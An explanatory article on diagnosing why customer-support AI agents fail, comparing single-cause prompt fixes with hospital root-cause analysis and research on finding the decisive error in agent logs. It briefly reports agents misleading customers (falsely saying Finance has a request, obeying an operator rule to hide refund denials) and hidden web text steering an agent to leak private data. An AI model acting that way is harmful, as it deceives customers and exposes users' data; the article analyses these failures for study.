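# Limits of single-cause diagnosis for failures of conversational AI agents

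## The failed conversation and the usual diagnosis

A conversational AI agent is a language model that talks with a user over several turns and can use tools, for instance to search a company's documents, change a booking or issue a refund. Banks, shops and software companies use such agents for customer support and internal work. When a conversation ends badly, someone at the company may read it to find out why. Often the reviewer finds that the agent's written instructions lacked a rule, adds the rule and closes the case.

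A single-cause diagnosis attributes a failure to one flaw. This is sometimes correct, but a mistake may pass through several parts of the agent and several turns of the conversation before it reaches the customer. Reading the conversation is not enough to determine whether fixing that flaw would have changed the outcome.

### What a conversational agent consists of

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as language models that use tools in a loop. The model writes the replies and decides when to call a tool. The deployer, the company that runs the agent, supplies the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the conversation starts. The deployer also connects the tools and the documents that the agent can search. Ordinary code, called scaffolding, assembles the model's input and carries out the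 tool calls. The user supplies messages, which may contain errors.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank in which an agent serves simulated customers. The agent starts with 14 tools and can use 51 more once it has found them in a collection of 698 documents. An average task requires about 19 of those documents and nine or ten tool calls. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card. Given the customer's past transactions, the rules for that card require the agent to cancel it instead, so an agent that freezes it fails the task.

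In the basic arrangement, the model keeps nothing from one turn to the next, which matters a great deal for diagnosis. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a manual for programmers, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's program sends the full conversation with every request. OpenAI also tells developers to append the model's previous output to the next input. Both companies now offer to store the conversation on their own servers. Developers then do not have to resend it, but the earlier turns are still part of the input, and OpenAI bills for them as input each time.

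A turn is one message from the user or one reply from the agent, including any tool calls made for that reply. The history is everything earlier in the conversation that the model receives as input for its next reply. A run is one complete conversation, including its tool calls and their results. In research papers, a run is called a trajectory or trace.

The model receives the conversation history each time it replies, so each reply becomes part of the input to the next. If the agent writes something false in its first reply, that sentence is in the input for every later reply, in the same form as the true ones. The model has no separate memory of how the sentence got there. According to Anthropic's manual, the earlier replies need not have come from Claude, since a developer can write them by hand. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes how one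 flawed step early in a run can cascade through later steps and become visible only at the end, which makes it hard to tell which step was responsible. Models also do measurably worse when they receive a task over several turns instead of all at once.

### A refund that went wrong

In this invented case, an online shop runs a support agent that can look up orders, search the shop's policies and pay refunds. A customer writes that a $200 coffee machine arrived nine days late. The shop's records show a delay of four days.

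The customer's message is turn 1. In turn 2 the agent replies without looking up the order, apologises that the machine came nine days late, and asks what the customer would like. The customer wants money back. In turn 4 the agent searches the policy documents and finds a policy that the shop withdrew months ago, which gave a full refund for deliveries more than a week late. The agent replies that this policy covers the order. The customer asks how much that means, and in turn 6 the agent promises the whole $200. The policy in force allows $20 for a four-day delay. The customer accepts, and in turn 8 the agent calls the refund tool, which pays the full amount because it has no upper limit.

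The next day a reviewer reads the run, notices the withdrawn policy, and opens the system prompt. It doesn't tell the agent to check that a policy is current. The reviewer adds that instruction, records its absence as the cause, and moves on to the next ticket.

Researchers now test agents on situations much like this one. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes six tasks from the support desk of an e-commerce company. In one, the agent has to summarise a ticket in which a customer says a staff member promised a full refund and a discount. In another, the customer demands a refund far larger than the small credit the agent is allowed to offer.

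The withdrawn policy is realistic too. *ContextNest* (2026) explains that a search system that indexes everything in storage, including version history, can return superseded documents alongside current ones. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examines a worse case, in which the store itself has marked a record as invalid but the record may still determine what the agent does. Checking where a document came from does not help here, because the harmful document is the deployer's own.

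### Failures, factors and what a review is asking

A failure is a run whose outcome does not meet the deployer's requirements. Shi and colleagues define this precisely by giving each task a target state for the bank's database. If the final state differs, the agent has failed, even if the conversation was pleasant. The same test works for the refund, where the ledger shows $200 and should show $20. It would miss failures that lie only in what the agent says. In the Era benchmark, for example, an agent can fail by telling a customer that Finance has the request when nobody sent it there.

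A contributing factor is anything whose absence would have made the failure less likely. The definition is based on likelihood because a model can write different replies to the same input, so removing a factor may lower the chance of failure without ruling it out. In the refund case, the factors include the customer's wrong figure, the agent's repetition of it, the old policy in the search index, the missing line in the system prompt and the refund tool's lack of a limit.

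Some of these contributing factors were in place before the customer wrote anything, which makes them standing conditions. They include the old policy, the tool's lack of a limit, and the missing line. Any other prompt flaw (a missing, wrong or ambiguous instruction in the system prompt) that contributes to a failure is also a standing condition. In one example of a wrong instruction, from the Era benchmark, the operator instructs the agent never to tell a customer that a refund was denied, and to say instead that the request is with Finance. An agent that obeys misleads the customer. The missing line therefore has no special status among the standing conditions. It had probably been missing through hundreds of harmless conversations, just as the tool had lacked a limit, and nothing in the run shows that it was the real cause.

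A reviewer who writes "cause: missing instruction" has given one answer to three questions: what triggered the failure, what made it possible, and what the team should change. The answers can differ. In the refund case, the trigger was the customer's figure of nine days, or more exactly the agent's repeating it without opening the order, though one could argue for the search in turn 4 instead. The old policy, the missing line and the unlimited tool made the overpayment possible. Choosing what to change is a practical decision that depends on cost, who controls each part, and how many other failures a change would prevent. A limit on refunds might well be the best change, even though the tool worked as its builders intended and didn't trigger the failure.

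Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, draw on the study of human error in aviation and similar fields and treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes. They separate system factors, such as training, the system prompt and scaffolding, from contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the available information. Both can lead to what they call cognitive errors, where the agent overlooks or misreads something or chooses badly. They list access to more tools than the task needs as a contextual factor.

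The scheme is useful in practice because different people can act on different factors. For example, hidden text on a web page might induce an agent to send a user's private data to a stranger. The text triggers the leak, and a scaffold that does not filter its inputs makes it possible. The developer could improve the filtering, and the agent's operators could block such sites.

Another of their examples shows how reviewing only the conversation can lead to the wrong diagnosis. A support agent normally bases its advice on a customer's order history, but it sometimes gives generic advice because a rate limit has blocked the lookup. Someone who read only the replies might well add a line to the prompt asking for more personal advice, which would leave the rate limit in place.

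### Why the prompt gets the blame

The system prompt is the easiest part of an agent to read. It is written in plain language, usually in one place, and is often short. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 52% of the deployed agents in its survey had prompts of under 500 tokens, or less than about a page of text. Other possible causes of failure are harder to inspect. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how users of Anthropic's research agent complained that it missed information that was easy to find. The team could not tell whether poor search queries, a bad choice of sources or failing tools were to blame. It could locate the failures only after it added tracing, a detailed record of what the agent did in production.

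The prompt is also easy to change. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2025) interviewed five practitioners who build applications on language models, including banking chatbots and call-centre tools. When they discovered a new failure, they typically added a policy rule to the prompt and ran a quick test. "If we could fix it with prompting, we did," one of them said. Another put safeguards into the system prompt because separate filters made the product too slow and because prompting allowed a quick response to new attacks. Five interviews cannot show how common this practice is, but the reasons these practitioners gave for it do not sound careless.

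The reviewer also has more control over the prompt than over the rest of the system. Most deployers use a vendor's model. Of the 20 agent projects that Pan and colleagues studied through interviews in 2025, 17 used closed models and 14 used off-the-shelf models without fine-tuning (further training on the deployer's own data). Teams told them that fine-tuning took a lot of effort and had to be redone whenever the vendor released a new version. In the accompanying survey, people wrote the system prompt by hand in 79% of deployed systems, with a model's help in more than half of those cases. The deployer cannot retrain the vendor's model or make customers count days correctly. In a large company, the reviewer may not control the policy archive or the payments software either.

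Another reason is hindsight. A reviewer who already knows what went wrong can write an instruction that would have forbidden almost any mistake. If the refund reviewer had noticed the nine days first, the missing line would have been "look up the order before confirming a delay". If the size of the payment had stood out, it would have been "never refund more than the current policy allows". All three lines were missing from the prompt. The absence of a relevant instruction is therefore weak evidence that its absence explains the failure. Accident investigators in other industries have long made similar complaints about the search for a root cause.

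Still, there is a good case for working this way. A prompt edit takes minutes, costs next to nothing and is easy to reverse. In late 2025 Anthropic recommended prompting over fine-tuning for reasons like these, adding that people can read a prompt and see exactly what information the model receives, which helps with debugging. Its advice on context engineering is to start with a minimal prompt and add clear instructions for failures found in early testing, which is more or less what the refund reviewer did. Sometimes the prompt is at fault. Ezell and colleagues cite a May 2025 change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok that led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. And fully investigating a $180 overpayment could easily cost more than $180. Over a year, a team that patches quickly and watches the results may do better than one that investigates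 every ticket.

This argument depends on how well the patches work, though, and Anthropic's advice has shifted somewhat. The current *Prompt engineering overview* no longer includes the list of advantages, but it still warns, as the older version did, that prompt engineering is not the best answer to every failed test. Anthropic's guidance on context engineering advises against filling a prompt with a long list of edge cases, which is what adding one line per failure eventually produces.

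Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that, for its newer models, the company deleted more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, and measured no loss on its coding evaluations. The company had also found single requests in which the system prompt, other instruction files and the user's own wishes contradicted each other. The result suggests that a line can stay in a prompt for a long time without doing any measurable good, although coding is very different from handling refunds, and a model cannot work out a shop's policies by good judgement.

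Deployers can also control an agent by means other than the prompt. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed also limited their agents' tools. Teams whose agents served outside customers restricted searches to chosen document stores and required a person's approval at critical steps. Either measure might have stopped the $200 refund, whatever the system prompt contained.

Suppose another customer overstates a delay next week, with the new line in place. If the search result includes a date or a notice of withdrawal, the agent may notice it and look for the current policy. Otherwise, the agent may have no way to follow the new instruction. In either case, it may still repeat the customer's figure without opening the order, and the refund tool will still pay any amount, so the new line may not prevent another failure.

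## What safety investigators learned from looking for a root cause

Hospitals have often responded to a failure with a new instruction, and researchers have collected and graded the results. Since the late 1990s, hospitals have used root-cause analysis, a range of techniques borrowed from aviation and nuclear power for working out how and why something went wrong, so that it doesn't happen again.

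*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a hospital where the same error happened again after an investigation. A patient came in for routine cataract surgery and received the wrong lens. Staff noticed soon afterwards and redid the operation safely. The investigators found that two lenses had been in the operating room, the right one from the surgeon and the wrong one from an assistant, and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol stressing that the surgeon was responsible for selecting the lens, started a training programme, improved its documentation and put up a poster about double checks. A year later another patient at the same hospital received the wrong lens, which the surgeon had chosen.

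A single repeat of a rare mistake doesn't prove the hospital's fix was useless, since nobody knows how many wrong lenses the protocol prevented between the two mistakes. But the investigators had named the second lens as a cause, and none of the measures Peerally and colleagues list would have kept a second lens out of the room. Similarly, the shop's search index held two policies, one in force and one withdrawn, and the reviewer's fix was to tell the agent to pick the right one.

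### How a root-cause analysis works

Norway's national guideline divides a root cause analysis into eight steps. *Hospital managers' experiences of conducting a root cause analysis* (Liepelt and Kirchhoff, 2025) traces them at a hospital where a baby had died unexpectedly during labour. A manager opens the analysis and sets its scope. A team then collects the facts, maps the sequence of events, identifies underlying causes, proposes actions with ways to follow them up, and writes the report. The manager decides which actions to approve and later checks whether they worked. The refund reviewer did most of this alone, probably in a few minutes, and didn't do the final check.

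For identifying causes, Hong Kong's public hospitals mostly use two tools, according to Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*. One is the fishbone diagram, which sorts possible causes onto branches by type. The other is the "five whys", a technique from Toyota's factories. The investigator states the problem and asks why it happened, then asks why about the answer, and continues until the fifth answer, which becomes the root cause. For the refund, it might go like this:

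1. Why did the shop pay $200 instead of $20? The agent had promised the customer a full refund.
2. Why did it promise that? It had found a policy that gave full refunds for deliveries more than a week late.
3. Why did it use a policy that the shop had withdrawn? It didn't check whether the policy was still in force.
4. Why didn't it check? Nobody had told it to.
5. Why had nobody told it? The person who wrote the system prompt hadn't thought about withdrawn policies.

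The chain ends at the prompt, so the obvious repair is to add a line to it. Every answer sounds right, but the reviewer could have asked a different question at almost any step. Asking why the old policy seemed to cover the order leads to the nine days, and to the agent's failure to open the order record. Asking why the search returned a withdrawn policy leads to the archive and whoever is supposed to clear it out. Asking why the tool paid so much leads to the missing limit, which may be missing because the shop built the tool for human staff. Two reviewers working separately could easily trace the failure to different departments, and the technique gives them no way to settle who is right.

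There is also no good reason to think the fifth answer is the best place to act. A limit on the refund tool could have blocked the $200 payment directly, whatever the answers to the later questions were.

The fourth answer has another weakness. Nobody had told the agent to check, but the claim that it would have checked if told to is a prediction, and asking "why" again does not test it.

### Why one flaw is seldom enough

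*How Complex Systems Fail*, by Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago, gives the best-known argument against the idea of a root cause. Cook observes that hospitals, power stations and transport systems always contain many flaws, but that their layers of defence stop most of these from doing harm. A disaster therefore takes several small failures, each necessary but sufficient only in combination. Cook concludes that naming one root cause afterwards is "fundamentally wrong", and attributes the habit to a social need to blame something specific.

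The refund fits this fairly well. If the customer had said four days, the old policy would not have applied. If the shop had removed the old policy from the index, the agent would presumably have found the current one. If the tool had had a $50 limit, the promise would still have been embarrassing, but the refund would not have gone through.

Still, the fact that every contributor was necessary doesn't show that one fix is too few, because removing any one of them would have prevented this accident. Cook's reply is that an identical accident was already very unlikely, because the mix of hidden flaws in a working system keeps changing. Fixing the last cause in the chain does little to prevent the next accident, and it usually makes the system more complicated, which makes new flaws harder to notice.

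That reply works better for a hospital than for a support agent. The shop's prompt, archive and refund tool stay the same in every conversation until someone changes them, and customers who overstate a delay can't be very rare, so the same failure could come back within a week. A deployer therefore gains more from blocking a known failure than Cook's reasoning suggests, provided that the fix does block it. But the reviewer never established whether the missing line was necessary in Cook's sense, so adding it may not block the failure.

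People who run large websites took up Cook's view early. Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) endorses it and also quotes the safety researchers Hollnagel, Woods, Dekker and Cook as saying that the conditions that combine into an accident are usually part of how people pursue success. For example, an agent that takes customers at their word keeps most conversations short and pleasant, and a refund tool without a limit saves someone from approving every payment. A reviewer who treats these only as defects may remove something that the shop relies on.

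In *Human error*, Reason (2000) compares a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm gets through when holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes come from active failures, the slips and mistakes of people in direct contact with the patient or the machine. Others come from latent conditions, also called standing conditions, which designers, managers and writers of procedures create, sometimes years earlier. The agent's repetition of the nine days resembles an active failure, while the old policy, the missing line and the unlimited tool are latent conditions.

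The distinction is useful in practice because a team can look for latent conditions before anything goes wrong, whereas the particular slip someone will make is hard to foresee. Anyone at the shop could have searched the index for withdrawn policies beforehand.

Reason contrasts this way of thinking with a "person approach", which attributes errors to forgetfulness, carelessness or poor motivation. Its usual remedies are retraining, posters, discipline and "writing another procedure (or adding to existing ones)". The reviewer's new line is another remedy of this kind. Reason accepts that the person approach is emotionally satisfying and convenient for managers, but objects that the same circumstances tend to provoke similar errors whoever is involved. If the shop switched to another vendor's model, that model would receive the same withdrawn policy from the same search.

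### Where an inquiry stops

*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), by Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, argues that what an investigation finds depends a good deal on when the investigators stop. Every event has earlier events and conditions behind it, so a chain of causes has no natural beginning, and the "root cause" is simply where the investigators stopped. If they want someone to blame, they tend to stop when they reach a suitable person. Leveson examined then-recent aerospace accidents involving software and found that most of the reports stopped after assigning blame, usually to the operators, without explaining why the operators had made their errors.

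The crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 shows how much room this leaves. The pilot asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, and then typed R into the flight computer. The computer took R to mean Romeo, a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward the mountains. Nobody disputes those events. Leveson lists seven explanations of the link between them:

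- the captain entered the name without the usual check by the other pilot;
- the pilot changed course without verifying the effect on the flight path;
- the chart identified Rozo as R, while the computer needed all four letters;
- the computer gave no sign that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest;
- the airline had not warned its pilots about beacons with duplicate identifiers;
- the company behind the charts and the navigation data had not told airlines how the two differed;
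- no worldwide standard governed such databases.

Each of these explains the crash, and each suggests a different repair. Leveson says the choice among them may depend more on the people choosing than on the accident.

Hollnagel calls the general problem "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, connect it to Leveson's point that stopping rules are arbitrary, which lets investigators' assumptions about how accidents happen largely decide which causes they emphasise. Those assumptions often come with the method. For example, the domino model of the 1930s describes an accident as a row of five falling dominoes, and *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* notes that four of the five mainly target the person as the cause. An investigator who uses that model will find a person at fault.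 In the same way, a support team whose incident form has a box for "prompt issue" but none for the archive will record a lot of prompt issues.

Office politics can also determine where an analysis stops. Peerally and colleagues describe hospital teams that settle on "a cause of mutual convenience", one that leaves out anything beyond the organisation's power to change. The refund inquiry ended in a similar way, at the first thing the reviewer could edit. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, lecture slides on Leveson's accident-analysis method, warns of "root cause seduction". Believing there is a root cause gives people an illusion of control, and they keep fixing symptoms while the same accident recurs.

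### Accidents as failures of control

In Leveson's alternative to the chain of events, investigators start with a constraint, a condition that the system has to maintain to stay safe. Then they ask which people or components should have enforced it and why they did not. At one English chemical plant, a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water. The constraint was that water had to be flowing whenever the catalyst started, so the programmers had to make the software always open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

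On this view, an accident can happen without anything breaking. The software of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft NASA lost in 1999, treated sensor noise as a sign that the craft had landed. Leveson argues that each component behaved as its designers had planned, and that the fault lay in how the components worked together.

For the refund, the constraint might be that no payment exceeds what the policy in force allows for the delay on record. The reviewer's new line covers only the policy and depends on the model to comply. The refund tool could enforce the whole constraint in code, since the shop's own systems hold both the policy and the delay. That might cost more than it saves, because someone would have to convert the policies into a form software can read and keep them up to date. The approach also suits payments better than conversation, because nobody can write a simple check for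 whether a reply misleads a customer.

Leveson also examines what information a controller receives. In several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators saw a signal that a valve had moved as ordered when it had not, because the signal reflected only the electrical command to the valve. An agent that receives the text of a policy without its status is in a similar position.

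### What hospitals did with their findings

Peerally and colleagues list eight problems with root-cause analysis as hospitals practise it. The name suggests that an incident has a single cause. Local staff usually run the analysis instead of trained accident investigators. Deadlines, hierarchy and the wish to stay on good terms with colleagues affect what goes into the report. The remedies are often poor, and by various estimates hospitals carry out only 45% to 70% of them. Findings often fail to reach the people who could use them. Teams analyse each incident by itself, so they miss patterns across incidents. Hospitals promise not to blame anyone, yet disciplinary and legal proceedings continue. Many people and organisations contribute to an outcome, and some of them, such as equipment suppliers, are outside the hospital's control.

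A team that runs a support agent would recognize most of these. The model's vendor is one of the many parties involved. A team that closes tickets one at a time can easily miss that ten small overpayments came from the same archive.

Researchers have studied the remedies in most detail, generally rating them on a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. A strong action changes the equipment, the surroundings or the process so that safety depends less on people remembering what to do. Examples are standardized equipment, a simpler procedure, or a device that physically prevents the wrong step. A medium action, such as a checklist, improves the system somewhat but still needs people to comply. A weak action asks people to behave differently, through training, warnings, double checks or a new procedure. The boundaries are a little odd, because a new procedure is weak while an improvement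 to an existing policy is medium. A new line in a system prompt could therefore count as either.

Kwok and colleagues applied this scale to all 214 reports on serious events that 43 public hospitals and institutes in Hong Kong produced over two years. Two reviewers graded the recommendations independently, and a third settled their disagreements. Of 760 recommendations, 2% were strong, 15% medium and 82% weak. Training and education alone made up 61%.

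The investigators named 504 causes in those reports, or 2.4 per report, so they had not generally stopped at one. About half were system factors, such as equipment and communication, yet only 18 recommendations were strong. This is partly because 87 of the 249 system factors were gaps in training, and more training is a natural answer to those. Even so, finding a cause in the system did not guarantee a change to the system. A team working on an AI agent could likewise list all five factors behind the refund and still only edit the prompt.

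The most common cause, at 30%, was that staff had not followed an existing policy. Many reports called this a violation, which implies intent, when someone had forgotten a step or been unaware of the situation. The investigators then did not ask why. Someone reviewing an agent can make the same mistake by writing "the model ignored the instruction" and repeating the instruction in capital letters.

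Lea, Lawton and colleagues found much the same pattern in *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation in Local Health Care Incident Investigations* (2023), a wider review of 11 studies from five countries and Hong Kong. They extracted 4,579 recommendations, of which 3,262 fitted the scale. Of those, 6.8% were strong and 65% were weak. Another 656, such as "provide counseling", were too vague to classify. The Hong Kong study is one of the 11 and supplied about a sixth of the recommendations, so the two results share some data.

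This is good evidence that hospitals mostly choose fixes that safety experts consider weak, but much poorer evidence that the fixes fail. Lea and colleagues say that scales for rating the strength of fixes have minimal empirical support in health care, and none of the 11 studies they reviewed reported comprehensively on whether incidents recurred. In one study, local managers judged that about 84% of 277 completed actions had made things better or much better. Managers are not neutral judges of their own hospital's work, but theirs were almost the only ratings of results that the review could report.

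### England's change of method

*How were patient safety incidents responded to*, a rapid review of 19 articles about England's National Health Service (NHS), found that root-cause analysis was the most commonly cited method of investigation. The service has since moved away from it. *A new approach to patient safety incident response* (Fowler, 2022) announced a new framework in August 2022. NHS organisations began to adopt it in autumn 2023, according to the campaign group Patient Safety Learning.

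NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework*, which replaces rules from 2015, tells organisations to use system-based methods instead of those that assume "simplistic, linear identification of a single cause". It bars these investigations from apportioning blame. It also drops the category of "serious incident", which had determined what staff must investigate. Some events, including deaths that probably resulted from problems in care, still require a full investigation. For many others, a hospital may decide against one if it is already working on the known contributing factors and checking whether its measures help. A company with thousands of failed conversations could use a similar rule, since repeated reviews of the same failure are unlikely to teach it much.

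Evaluations so far mostly cover how the change is going. Seventeen organisations tried an early version, and an independent evaluation found widespread support. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, reported a more mixed picture in its 2025 report *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*. Staff welcomed the move away from blame. Many knew the new tools existed but lacked the support and expertise to use them. Because they were short of time, investigators still relied on written statements where the framework recommends interviews. Some people attended the training in their own time because their employer had set none aside.

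More research is under way or has recently finished. NHS England says a publicly funded study of the framework's implementation and impact began in May 2022. The Health Research Authority's *Evaluation of PSIRF Implementation* describes a one-year project at University College London, and Health Innovation Network's *Piloting the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) in General Practice (GP)* (2026) covers the second year of a trial among family doctors. Support among staff matters, but it does not show that fewer patients come to harm.

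### The case for root-cause analysis

Much of the criticism of root-cause analysis concerns bad practice, as the critics partly admit. Peerally and colleagues call the method promising, and argue that hospitals imported it without the trained investigators who make it work in other industries. The eight Norwegian steps don't require a single cause. An investigator who asks "why" along several branches gets a tree of causes, and the main problem with "root cause" is then the name, which suggests there is only one.

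An inquiry also has to stop somewhere. Leveson's argument about stopping rules applies to her own method, since investigators can always ask why the payments team built the tool that way or who set its budget. Stopping where the team can act is a sensible way to save effort. But recording that point as the cause is harmful, because the next person to read the file will assume that someone checked the archive and found nothing wrong.

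The alternatives to root-cause analysis have not been shown to work better, either. Lea and colleagues found no evidence in their studies that investigating incidents and making recommendations improves safety. This weakens the case for root-cause analysis, but it doesn't support the alternatives. England has replaced one method that has little evidence behind it with another, because the new one is based on a more convincing theory of how accidents happen. That may well be the right decision.

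### What carries over to agents

A prompt edit resembles retraining a nurse. Both are meant to change how whoever made the mistake acts next time, and both leave the surroundings as they were. A prompt edit has the advantage of reaching every later conversation, while a nurse may forget the training or change jobs. But a nurse who learns that withdrawn policies are a problem can phone someone to ask, while an agent can do only what its tools allow. The hospital grades are a reason to suspect prompt edits, so a deployer has to measure how well each kind of fix works for its own agent.

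Hospital investigators reconstruct events from medical records, staff rotas and the memories of people who may fear for their jobs. The log of an agent's run is far more complete, but it doesn't show which part of the input made the model write what it did. Reviewers who read the log are also still prone to hindsight bias, which Cook considers the primary obstacle to accident investigation.

An agent reviewer can rerun a failure, which a hospital or an airline cannot do. Nobody can put the Cali crew back in the cockpit with a corrected chart to see whether the aircraft still turns, so all seven explanations remain plausible. The refund reviewer can restore the conversation to the point just before the agent searched for a policy, add the missing line to the prompt, and let the agent continue. The reviewer can also leave the prompt unchanged and remove the old policy instead. Each version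 needs several attempts because the model's replies vary, and someone has to play the customer. The reviewer can then answer the fourth "why" by counting how often the failure recurs in each version. Before starting, the reviewer has to choose where to restart the conversation, which could arguably have gone wrong at turn 2, 4 or 8.

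## Finding the turn where the conversation went wrong

A reviewer starts by reading the run from the beginning and marking each turn where something went wrong. In the refund conversation, a careful reader could mark all four of the agent's replies. The agent confirmed a nine-day delay without opening the order (turn 2), applied a withdrawn policy (turn 4), promised $200 (turn 6) and paid it (turn 8). The shop's reviewer marked turn 4 and stopped there. A long run may have too many marked turns to test them all by replay, so it helps to know which to try first. Researchers have mostly approached this by looking for one step that matters more than the rest.

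### The decisive step

Research papers usually count in steps instead of turns. A step is a single reply or tool call, so one turn can contain several. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, use a definition that comes from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark (a set of cases with known answers, for comparing methods). Take a failed run and replace the agent's action at step t with a correct one. Keep everything before step t as it was, and let the agent continue from there. If the new run succeeds, step t is a decisive error. A run can contain several decisive errors, and the decisive step is the earliest of them:

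t* = min { t : correcting step t alone turns the failure into a success }

If the agent in the refund case had opened the order in turn 2, it would have seen a delay of four days, the withdrawn policy would not have applied, and the agent would presumably have paid $20. Correcting only turn 8 also works, at least judging by the ledger, because the agent then pays $20 after promising $200. Correcting only turn 6 works too. Turn 4 is less clear, since an agent that found the current policy but still believed the delay was nine days might have paid some other wrong amount. Turn 2 is the decisive step because it is the earliest one whose correction works. The customer's message in turn 1 doesn't qualify because the definition considers only the agent's actions.

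Jin and colleagues call this step "unique by definition", which is true only because the definition picks the earliest one. This uniqueness doesn't show that the later errors mattered less. The definition also assumes that at least one correction would fix the failure by itself, but some failures have no such correction.

Which turn counts as decisive also depends on how good the correction is allowed to be. If the corrected agent can look up the order, read the current policy and offer $20 straight away at turn 2, almost any early reply can count as decisive, including replies nobody would call mistakes. Labelers can avoid this by considering only steps that contain an error, but then the answer depends on what they consider an error.

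*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) defines the decisive step differently. When an agent does harm, the decisive step is the earliest action after which the goal is out of reach. In the refund case that is turn 8, because until then the shop could still have paid the right amount. The other definition picks the turn where the trouble started, six turns before this last chance to stop it. Both definitions are reasonable, but a report that only names turn 8 as the decisive step could mislead a colleague who has the other one in mind.

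### How well models read a transcript

Who&When contains 184 failed runs in which experts labelled the decisive step. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 126 come from CaptainAgent and 58 from Magentic-One, both multi-agent systems in which agents with different roles pass messages to each other to solve a task. The Magentic-One runs last 52 turns on average, and the decisive error comes at around the sixteenth.

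No customer takes part in these runs. Most research on finding the decisive step studies systems of this kind, so its results may not carry over to support conversations, where one agent deals with a customer whose own messages may be wrong.

The benchmark tested three ways for a language model, called a judge, to read a log:

- The judge receives the whole log at once and names the step.
- The judge receives the log one step at a time and says after each step whether the decisive mistake has happened yet.
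- The judge says which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on until one step is left.

Each method has a weakness. A judge that reads the whole log sees the outcome, so it is open to the same hindsight bias as a human reviewer. Reading step by step hides the outcome, but then the judge has to recognise a mistake before it has done any harm, and "I'm sorry it came nine days late" looks harmless. Repeatedly halving the log takes only about six questions for a run of 52 turns, but one wrong answer early on discards the half that contains the mistake, and the judge never returns to it.

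The 2025 results were poor. Naagarajan and Streif report that judges named the right step in 25.5% of the automatically generated runs (those from CaptainAgent) and 8.8% of the longer, hand-built ones. A rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, does better than those judges on the hand-built runs, where it is right 12% of the time.

Later methods score much higher. Naagarajan and Streif list best published results of 52% on the automatic runs and 28% on the hand-built ones. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang et al. trained a small model for the task, and it beat large general models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro by up to 18%. Jin and colleagues trained a network to pick out the decisive step using the internal activations of a larger language model as it read each step. This beat the strongest earlier method in their comparison by about 6 percentage points on the automatic runs and 9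 on the hand-built ones.

Larger models are not reliably better at finding the turn where a conversation went wrong when they are given only the log and a question. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found low step accuracy for every model tested and no clear trend with size. On the hand-built runs, commercial models did only modestly better than much smaller open ones.

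Some of the difficulty may come from giving judges incomplete records. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) points out that existing benchmarks record only what the agents wrote and omit the inputs and context that developers use when debugging. In the refund case, a judge that saw only the agent's replies could not know that the policy was withdrawn or that the order record showed four days. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) instead gives its judges the complete record of each run, including configuration, logs and leftover files.

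### Planted mistakes

Labelling by hand is slow, so newer benchmarks often plant the error. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) replay the first part of a successful run exactly and then inject a failure, so they know the correct label in advance. They built 12,326 failed runs this way, drawing on 26 other benchmarks.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested judges on 311 of these runs, in which an agent plays a text-based household game for 30 steps. GPT-4.1 found the planted error in 58.8% of the runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. These scores are far higher than those from 2025, but the runs are different, and the planted errors were easy to spot for a reason that has little to do with diagnosis.

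Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that counts words. It was given one step at a time, without the task or any other step, and picked the planted error in all 311 runs. It also picked the planted error in 95% of 3,276 runs of a second agent system. In one of the planted errors, the agent says a book is ready to be placed although an earlier step had established that the book wasn't there. A person would have to compare the two steps to notice the mistake. The classifier couldn't compare steps, so it must have relied on the way planted errors are worded.

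The household game had a second giveaway. The log contained none of the agent's reasoning after the planted error, so picking the last step with reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. Small models trained on these labels scored almost 100%, so a company choosing a tool by its benchmark score would have picked them over GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training. But when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points. The other two lost at most 9, probably because they had been reading the run for its content.

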